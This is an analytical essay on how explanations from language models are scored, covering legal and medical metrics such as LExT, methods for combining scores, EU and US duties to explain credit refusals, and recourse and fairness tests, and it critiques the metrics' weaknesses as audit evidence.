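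Accuracy does not predict the expert ratings well either. The researchers also tested the models on 54 cases from another collection, ILDC_expert. The original Llama 2 predicted 23 of the outcomes correctly (42.6%) and INLegalLlama predicted 72.2%, but the experts rated their explanations almost equally, at 3.65 and 3.67. If the ratings and the accuracy come from the same outputs, Llama 2's explanations of its 31 wrong predictions must have averaged more than 2.6, even if all 23 explanations of correct predictions received a 5. The experts evidently gave some credit to explanations of wrong predictions, and a reader who saw only the ratings would think the two models equally good.

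Adhikary and colleagues use similar columns. Their dataset has 1,623 cases in which legal experts marked the passages that make each of seven sections of the criminal code apply. They measure accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven sections. Experts rated 49 explanations per model from 0 to 4 on how well each supported the section the model had chosen.

| Model | Macro-F1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Expert rating | Ratings of 0 |
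|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 3.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 3.83 | 1 |
| Claude | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 3.16 | 10 |

BERTScore and ROUGE-L rank Llama second, while the experts rank it last. The experts' ranking matches the ranking by macro-F1, though four models are too few to rule out chance.

The ratings mostly reflect how often a model failed completely. Nearly all explanations received either a 4 or a 0, and some of Llama's zeros were for cases where it gave no explanation. Without the zeros, Llama's average would be 3.97, slightly above GPT-4's 3.92. If the BERTScore average also left out the missing explanations, BERTScore and the expert ratings may differ less on Llama's writing than the columns suggest.

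The experts judged how well each explanation supported the section the model had chosen, so a well-argued case for the wrong section could receive a 4. Some ratings are also hard to understand. For the section on destroying evidence, an explanation about landowners claiming extra compensation received a 4, while one about handing over a victim's remains received a 0.

### Explaining can change the accuracy

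Accuracy is only relevant to an explanation if it was measured while the model was explaining itself. INLegalLlama correctly predicted 76.1% of the PredEx outcomes when it also had to explain them, but only 52.0% when it gave the prediction alone. The researchers suggest that the explanation works like a chain of thought. In Adhikary and colleagues' study, GPT-4's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when prompts with examples also required reasoning, while Llama's fell from 0.64 to 0.57.

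Training on explanations can have a similar effect. In *e-ViL*, training FME to answer and explain together raised its accuracy on VCR from 35.7% to 48.9%. The other changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

In both legal studies, the most accurate system gave no explanations. On PredEx, a version of the classifier RoBERTa reached 78.2%, two points above INLegalLlama. On the criminal code, a classifier called InLegalBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with GPT-4's 0.75. Multiplying accuracy by an explanation score would give both classifiers 0, since they have no explanations to score. If the two scores are reported separately, a court can decide how much accuracy it would give up to get explanations.

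### A single number for plausibility and faithfulness

Shailya and colleagues combine scores differently in LExT, their measure for medical explanations. It has five parts:

- **Correctness:** the cosine similarity between the explanation and a reference, weighted by the medical terms they share.
- **Consistency:** one minus the variance of the cosine similarity over five runs of the same prompt and over three paraphrases of it.
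- **Question answering:** a larger model writes questions from the explanation, and the score is the share that the explained model thinks the explanation can answer.
- **Counterfactual stability:** whether the explained model changes its answer when it receives a version of its explanation rewritten to support the opposite answer.
- **Contextual faithfulness:** whether the explained model admits that it lacks information after the researchers black out words it had named as essential.

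The first two parts average to plausibility P, and the other three are supposed to average to faithfulness F. The final score starts from the average of P and F and subtracts a penalty for the difference between them:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

Putting both terms over the same denominator gives

T = [(P + F)² − (P − F)²] / (2(P + F))

The squares P² and F² cancel in the numerator, which leaves 4PF, so

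T = 4PF / (2(P + F)) = 2PF / (P + F)

The LExT score is the harmonic mean of plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F), the same formula that combines precision and recall into F1. The researchers tested six models on two datasets, QPain (cases about whether to give a patient pain medication) and PubMedQA (questions about medical studies). On QPain, Google's Gemma had a plausibility of 0.7942 and a faithfulness of 0.2341, so its LExT score is 2 × 0.7942 × 0.2341 / 1.0283 ≈ 0.362, which matches the published value. The plain average of the two is 0.514.

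The same difference between P and F incurs a larger penalty when both scores are low, although the researchers say they chose the penalty so that small disagreements would not count disproportionately against models with low scores. With P = 0.9 and F = 0.7, the penalty is 0.04/3.2 = 0.0125. With P = 0.3 and F = 0.1, the difference is the same but the penalty is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, four times as large.

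LExT also has no term for whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer lowers the score only indirectly, mainly because the explanation is compared with a reference that explains the correct answer. The medical model Meditron had the lowest LExT score of the six models on PubMedQA, although its accuracy of 74.4% was the second highest among the five models with a figure in their own documentation.

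### The published totals

The published faithfulness totals do not match the paper's description of how to calculate them. On QPain, Llama 3 scored 0.214 for question answering, 0.405 for counterfactual stability and 0.764 for contextual faithfulness. These scores average 0.461, but the published total is 0.585, which is the average of the last two. Eleven of the 12 published totals match the average without question answering, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains the omission. The exception is Meditron's total on QPain, 0.192, which matches neither average.

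Including all three parts changes the QPain results as follows:

| Model | Plausibility | Faithfulness, published | Faithfulness, all three parts | LExT, published | LExT, all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.764 | 0.585 | 0.461 | 0.662 | 0.575 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.771 | 0.317 | 0.272 | 0.449 | 0.402 |
| Gemma | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.362 | 0.338 |
| BioMistral | 0.766 | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.317 |
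| Phi 3.5 | 0.713 | 0.196 | 0.182 | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Meditron | 0.656 | 0.192 | 0.259 | 0.297 | 0.372 |

Meditron moves from last place to third, unless one of its published component scores is a misprint. On PubMedQA, MMed-Llama 3 rises from 0.518 to 0.549 and overtakes Llama 3, which falls from 0.534 to 0.520. These changes weaken one of the paper's main conclusions, that general-purpose models such as Llama 3 produce better explanations than models trained on medical texts, though Gemma, another general-purpose model, remains first on PubMedQA.

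### What the parts of LExT measure

Consistency lies between 0.964 and 0.999 for every model on both datasets, so half of plausibility is nearly constant. Consistency is one minus the variance of five accuracy scores. If those scores lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.24, so consistency can't fall below 0.76. In one of the paper's examples, three of five runs gave sensible explanations of why short-stay hospital wards work, and the other two produced only a chatbot's greetings. The five accuracy scores were 0.874, 0.914, 0.849, 0 and 0.45. Their variance is 0.123, so consistency is still 0.88. Dividing the variance by its maximum before subtracting it would give 0.49, which better describes a model that fails two times in five.

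Averaging correctness with a number close to 1 also hides low correctness. Phi 3.5 had a correctness of only 0.269 on PubMedQA but a plausibility of 0.634. Because consistency depends only on the similarity scores, a model that wrote the same irrelevant greeting every time would get a perfect consistency score.

Scores on the question-answering test ranged from 0.114 to 0.512, which is low for a test that should be easy to pass, since its questions come from the explanation itself. The scores may be low because the explained model misjudges whether its explanation answers a question. In one example, the explanation recommends increasing a painkiller by 0.25 mg every two to three minutes. When asked how often the dose could be increased and by how much, the model replied that the explanation did not answer the question. This lowered the model's faithfulness score, although the mistake has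 no bearing on how the model reached its recommendation.

Counterfactual stability may reward compliance. The prompt contains the rewritten explanation and the question, but not the patient's case, and requires a one-word answer. A model that goes along with the prompt will change its answer and pass. If the bank's model received "approved because her debts are low for her income" and was asked only for a decision, it might well answer "approved" and pass, even though the postcode was the reason for the original refusal.

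Another problem is that the scoring ranks unusable replies above unchanged answers. A changed answer gets +1, an unusable reply 0 and an unchanged answer −1, which the researchers then rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. A model that always replies with nonsense therefore scores 0.5, while one that never changes its answer scores 0. In one case, the model got the lowest mark for an answer a doctor could reasonably have given. It had recommended a strong painkiller for a man with a fracture. The rewritten explanation suggested milder treatment but still described his pain as severe, and the model recommended the strong painkiller again.

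A model can also get a perfect score for contextual faithfulness by always replying that it doesn't know. Shailya and colleagues noticed that Meditron gave "Unknown" by default, which helps to explain its 0.589 on QPain. Conversely, a model with several good reasons for its answer can score low because it can still answer when one word is missing. In one example, the researchers asked a model whether blood-thinning treatment is safe for trauma patients. The model replied that it lacked information when they removed all five key words, but only once when they removed the words one at a time, so it scored 0.2.

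### Reusing the faithfulness part

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, from August 2026, used a modified version of LExT's faithfulness score. The researchers included all three parts in the average and scored an unusable reply to a reversed explanation as 0, the same as an unchanged answer. They also had the model being explained write the questions and reversed explanations, which is cheaper than using a larger model.

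They compared this score with a second test, which edits the explanation to support another answer. This test is similar to LExT's counterfactual stability, yet the two methods disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of the disagreement comes from the cutoff, because the researchers called an explanation faithful under LExT's score only if it was in the top quarter for its dataset and model. If the second test called 75% of explanations faithful, the two methods would have to disagree on at least half of them, even if they ranked the explanations identically. If it called 50% faithful, two unrelated scores would also disagree on about half.

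The study also tested whether explanations with high scores are more useful as examples. Four models answered questions from six datasets, with six solved and explained examples in each prompt. Choosing the examples with the highest LExT scores, instead of choosing at random, raised accuracy by an average of one percentage point. But this gain comes entirely from one of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, Llama 3.3 70B on school mathematics, where accuracy rose by 35 points from an unusually low 55%. Over the other 23 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points. Choosing the examples with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, so the score may be more useful for rejecting poor examples than for finding good ones. These results only measure how useful the explanations are as examples, and a faithful explanation of a strange decision could be a very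 bad example.

### What a weak component can hide behind

The table applies four ways of combining scores to some invented systems:

| Accuracy | Explanation score | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Both at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 | No |
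| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |

An average lets a strong component fully make up for a weak one, so the first two systems tie. Unequal weights can make this worse. If accuracy has a weight of 80%, the third system scores 0.72 and the first only 0.60, although all of the third system's explanations are worthless. Someone also has to choose the weights, and a developer could do so after seeing the results.

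A product or harmonic mean is 0 if either component is 0, but the harmonic mean gives developers a much stronger incentive to improve the weaker component. For the second system, raising the explanation score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product and about 0.10 to the harmonic mean, while raising accuracy by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the product and 0.01 to the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean also can't be more than twice the smaller component. With a faithfulness of 0.234, Gemma's LExT score could not have risen above 0.38 even with perfect plausibility.

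LExT takes a harmonic mean of P and F, which limits how much a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. But P and F are themselves averages, so a low component within either can still be offset. On QPain, Gemma's contextual faithfulness was 0, but averaging it with counterfactual stability gave a faithfulness of 0.234. A harmonic mean of those two components would have made the whole score 0.

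The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are combined. The published LExT scores are harmonic means of a model's average plausibility and average faithfulness. Suppose half of a model's explanations are perfectly plausible but entirely unfaithful, and the other half are the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so the model scores 0.5, even though none of its explanations is both plausible and faithful. Taking the harmonic mean for each explanation and then averaging would give 0.

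Setting a minimum threshold for each component prevents such compensation and shows which component failed. This suits cases where one kind of failure is unacceptable however good the rest is, as when a law requires a bank to give a true reason for every refusal. The bank could then choose the most accurate system that passes. But with a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.49 fails, so the fourth system in the table fails while the much weaker fifth one passes.

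Small samples make this worse. Suppose a bank requires 80% of a model's explanations to be acceptable and has experts check 50 of them. A model whose true rate is 85% would fail about 12% of the time.

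## What does the law require of an explanation, and can a score show that it is met?

When a bank refuses a loan, both EU and US law can entitle the applicant to an explanation. EU data-protection law requires an understandable account of how an automated system used her data, and US credit law requires the specific main reasons for the refusal. Neither sets a minimum score or requires the text to resemble one that a loan officer would have written.

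### Duties in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The bank must then let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

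These duties can apply to a company that only calculates credit scores. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The most important ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received also showed that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

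The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough. If the real assessment differed from the result she was given, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real assessment.

Under the ruling, a national court could also find it sufficient, for profiling like this, to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Giving this counterfactual information is one way to comply, not a separate duty. In the loan example, the explanation might read, "With a different postcode we would have approved your application. Lower debts would not have changed the decision."

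An applicant can seldom check such a statement herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check whether the account was accurate. The CJEU did not make this list a minimum requirement. But a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A court could therefore test an explanation against the real system even if the applicant could not.

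The EU's AI Act adds two provisions on high-risk systems, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them, such as banks, to interpret the output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This right can apply even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

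These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems but is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties.

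### Duties in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant she can request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

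In its official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of her car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

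The CFPB accepts several ways of selecting the principal reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose another bank uses a scorecard that gives points for each factor:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
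| Debts | 20 | 30 | 41 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 44 |
| Postcode | 5 | 25 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 20 points short on postcode, 10 on debts and 5 on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 21 points short on debts, 19 on postcode and 9 on income. Her main reason is postcode by the first method and debts by the second. A test that accepts only one order of reasons could therefore fail a lawful notice. A language model does not assign points to each factor, so a bank that uses one has to estimate each factor's influence in another way.

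On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One was about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on a standard checklist of reasons if those reasons did not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

The duty remains because it comes from Regulation B, not the circulars. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the withdrawals are not necessarily final, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the CFPB did not question the guidance's conclusions in its withdrawal notice. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that on May 5, 2026, the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, which restated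 the duty for lenders that use AI. This is unconfirmed, and the number could be a mistake for the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

States are adding their own rules. From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

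### Turning the duties into tests

The table sets out tests for four of these requirements and for equal quality across groups, which none of these laws expressly requires.

| Requirement | What bears on it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | A search for vague phrases, or an LLM judge with a rubric | Similarity to a reference |
| Reasons actually used | Changing the stated factor and running the model again | Similarity to a reference, or a judge that sees only the text and the file |
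| Intelligibility | Asking applicants what they understood, with readability formulas as a rough screen | Task accuracy |
| Contestability | Making the suggested change and repeating the decision, plus a check that the real reason appears | The number of correct reasons |
| Equal quality across groups | Changing only the applicant's group and comparing the explanations | An average score over all applicants |

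Specificity is the easiest requirement to check automatically. A program can search for vague phrases like "internal standards", and an LLM judge can catch less obvious cases, such as "her overall financial profile". Similarity scores are a poor guide because a lawful notice can be very short. "Length of residence" has a ROUGE-L recall of only 2/6, or 0.33, against the reference "too short a period of residence", although the CFPB accepts either wording.

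Whether the reasons are the ones actually used is a question of faithfulness. Resemblance would not settle it even if the bank had a correct reference. Suppose the engineers replace the loan officer's explanation with "refused because of her postcode". The model could write "refused because of her debts", which omits the real reason, or just "postcode", which names it. The table uses the invented word vectors from the earlier example of averaging:

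| Notice | ROUGE-L | Cosine of averaged vectors | Real reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refused because of her debts" | 0.80 | 0.98 | No |
| "postcode" | 0.20 | 0.78 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.80, the false notice passes on both scores and the true one fails on both. Rerunning the model after changing the debts and the postcode in the file would give the right result.

A loan officer's explanation is the right reference in one situation, when an application passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses it. The CFPB requires the reasons for that refusal to come from the officer's review. Her explanation would describe the actual decision if she reported her reasons honestly.

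For intelligibility, researchers often use the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula gives the paraphrase about the woman's debts a grade of 1.6, the postcode explanation 3.8 and the vague explanation 10.7. It correctly rates the vague explanation as the hardest to read, but the paraphrase it rates as the easiest is false. The single word "postcode" gets 8.4 because the formula is unreliable for such short texts. Only a test with applicants can show what they understood. It should include questions about the decision, because in the study by Hong and Roth, explanations made people more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

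Whether someone can contest a decision depends partly on knowing which factors produced it, and a faithful explanation reports those factors. A woman who learns that her postcode decided her application can challenge its use, even if she doesn't intend to move. Someone else may only want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. An explanation can be good for contesting a decision but poor for recourse, or the reverse.

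### Would the advice work?

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether explanations of refusals give recourse. Language models only explained the decisions, which came from seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). None involved loans. Because the rules were exact, a program could work out every change that would reverse a refusal.

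In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation generated by the model Gemma-4-12B gave only the high assets as the reason. It was true and cited the right rule, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would refuse them because of the home.

An explanation is "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. Let C be the cited facts that the person could change without asking for something else. Let R₁ to Rₖ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. Then

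the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if C shares at least one fact with every set R₁, …, Rₖ

If C contains no fact from one of these sets, the facts in that set stay as they were and still lead to a refusal. In the housing case the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation must cite both facts. If the sets were {assets, income} and {income, home}, citing income alone would be enough.

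The benchmark has 420 refusals, half of them with at least two reasons. Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In six of the seven rule systems, no single correct reason gave recourse in 95 to 100% of the refusals with several reasons. The table shows how often explanations were recourse-valid:

| Separate reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every reason | Open models with reasoning on | Leading commercial models |
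|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

For refusals with one reason, checking whether the explanation named a real reason separated valid from invalid explanations by the small models with an AUROC of 0.93. For refusals with several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The performance of LLM judges depended on both the wording of the rubric and the choice of judge. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they had the same weakness as the check, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67.

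Recourse validity is a lenient test because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar V therefore also applied the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, 37 to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, depending on the model, but their advice worked as written in only 8 to 56% of cases. Asking three models to say exactly what had to change hardly affected recourse validity, but asking for every reason raised it for all 14 open models that had been below 90%.

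These figures do not estimate how often real applicants receive bad advice, because the cases were artificial combinations of facts and no applicants took part. A language model extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and on 200 explanations this method gave the same verdict as one human labeler 95% of the time. Many of the benefit refusals depended on facts that an applicant can't change, such as citizenship. Because of this, applicants could not reverse 45 to 86% of the refusals that had several reasons, depending on the program. The study did not test whether models would tell them so.

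Recourse validity is also different from compliance with Regulation B. If five separate rules block an application, a notice can follow the CFPB's advice to give no more than four reasons, and the applicant can still be refused again after fixing all of them. Conversely, a notice that lists every changeable fact in the file will be recourse-valid whenever recourse exists, but it will misstate the reasons if the decision depended on only one of those facts. Recourse validity is closer to the counterfactual information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the CJEU treated as one possible way to explain a credit profile.

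### Do different groups get equally good explanations?

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) compared explanations of decisions about people who differed only in a demographic attribute such as gender, race, age or religion, usually signaled by a name. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model to justify it. The study used 80 scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, and five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

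Veldanda compared the two texts in each pair on eight measures, including length, sentiment, expressions of doubt and Flesch-Kincaid grade. A program counted distinct reasons by grouping sentences whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. On average, the texts in a pair differed by 29.9 words, 3.7 reasons and 2.0 school grades. The medians were lower, at 13.5 words, 2 reasons and 1.3 grades, so a minority of pairs with large gaps raised the averages. All eight differences were highly significant.

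That significance is weak evidence of bias, because the study tested only whether the absolute differences were greater than zero. Two different texts will usually differ in length. If lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26.5 words, two randomly chosen texts would differ by an average of 1.13 × 26.5 ≈ 29.9 words even without bias. The study reports no baseline with two names from the same group, which would show how much the wording changes when only an irrelevant detail changes.

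Signed differences are more informative because random variation cancels out. Veldanda reports 25 of them across five kinds of comparison and five measures, and four were significant at the 5% level. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and had 1.25 more reasons. Those for Muslims had 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were 0.58 grades harder to read. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25, so some of these differences may be real. But the religious comparison used only eight scenarios, and explanations for racial minorities and White people did not differ significantly on any of the five measures.

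The study also has a measure meant to approximate faithfulness. The model also justifies the opposite decision in the same scenario, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two explanations. A high score means the explanation changes with the decision. But the model had not made either decision, so it had no reasons to report and could score well by giving a different justification for each. Veldanda describes the measure as a heuristic. Telling two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat groups equally, reduced the gaps between groups on this measure by 78 to 95%, but the explanations may just have become more generic. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

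A better version of this test would have the model make the decision too, use several names per group, and ask people whether both applicants received equally useful reasons. A short notice that gives the real reason is more useful than a long one that omits it.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB finalized a rule under which the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the removal of the "effects test", and the rule took effect on July 21, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Treating applicants differently because of race or sex is still illegal. A test that changes only a name is closer to testing for different treatment than for disparate impact, so its results could still matter to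 a lender, though no court is known to have ruled on unequal explanations of this kind.

### Scores as audit evidence

Many papers cite a law to show why their metric matters but don't test whether explanations meet the law's requirements. Veldanda cites Article 13 of the AI Act as requiring, from August 2026, justifications that let people understand and contest decisions. But Article 13 concerns the organizations that use a system, Article 86 covers the people affected, and the duties for high-risk systems start after that date. The study measures differences in style and content but doesn't test whether anyone could contest a decision.

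Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) also start from legal duties in *LLM-FACETS*, citing the AI Act's requirements for documentation and human oversight. Their tool lets compliance officers calculate BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and other scores in a browser. This makes the scores easier to obtain, but it does not make similarity to a reference a legal criterion. Arunkumar V comes closer to testing such a criterion by checking what would reverse a decision. The same paper mentions Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), who use a logic solver to check whether the justification for a benefits decision is consistent with the statute. That check tests a legal criterion, but consistency with the law does not show that the stated reason was the one used.

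There is still a good case for using automatic scores as evidence. If a bank records the metric's version, encoder and settings, an auditor can recalculate a BERTScore and get the same number. Lucas and colleagues checked 18 metric implementations against standard libraries, because different versions of BLEU can give different scores for the same text. Their tool calculates these scores on the organization's own server, whereas sending applicants' files to an outside LLM judge would transfer personal data, and the GDPR requires a formal agreement with the provider for that.

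Automatic checks can also cover every notice, whereas people can read only a sample. A bank could search all its refusals for vague phrases, or compare notices before and after a model update. A sudden fall in similarity to earlier notices would be a good reason to read some of the new ones, though it would not show that they were unlawful. Tests that change an applicant's file and rerun the model give stronger evidence about the real reasons for a refusal, and a bank can automate those too.

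The argument against treating a threshold score as compliance is that the bank owes an explanation to each applicant. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and gives 4% of them a false reason. A test that catches 90% of the false notices and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would catch 360 false notices, miss 40 and flag 480 true ones. Of the notices that pass, 99.6% would be true, which would look excellent in an audit, but 40 people would not have received the real reason.

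A threshold also gives developers a target, which they could meet by training the model to imitate approved notices. A combined score such as LExT can let clear wording partly make up for a false reason, which Regulation B does not allow. Terms such as "meaningful" and "intelligible" leave room for judgement, so a court can reject an explanation whatever its score.

If one of the 40 applicants complains, the bank will need evidence about her case, so it should have kept her file, the model version and settings, the notice, and the results of any tests in which it changed the stated factors. If it has replaced the model without keeping a copy, it can no longer test whether her postcode decided the outcome, even though it can still recalculate the notice's BERTScore.
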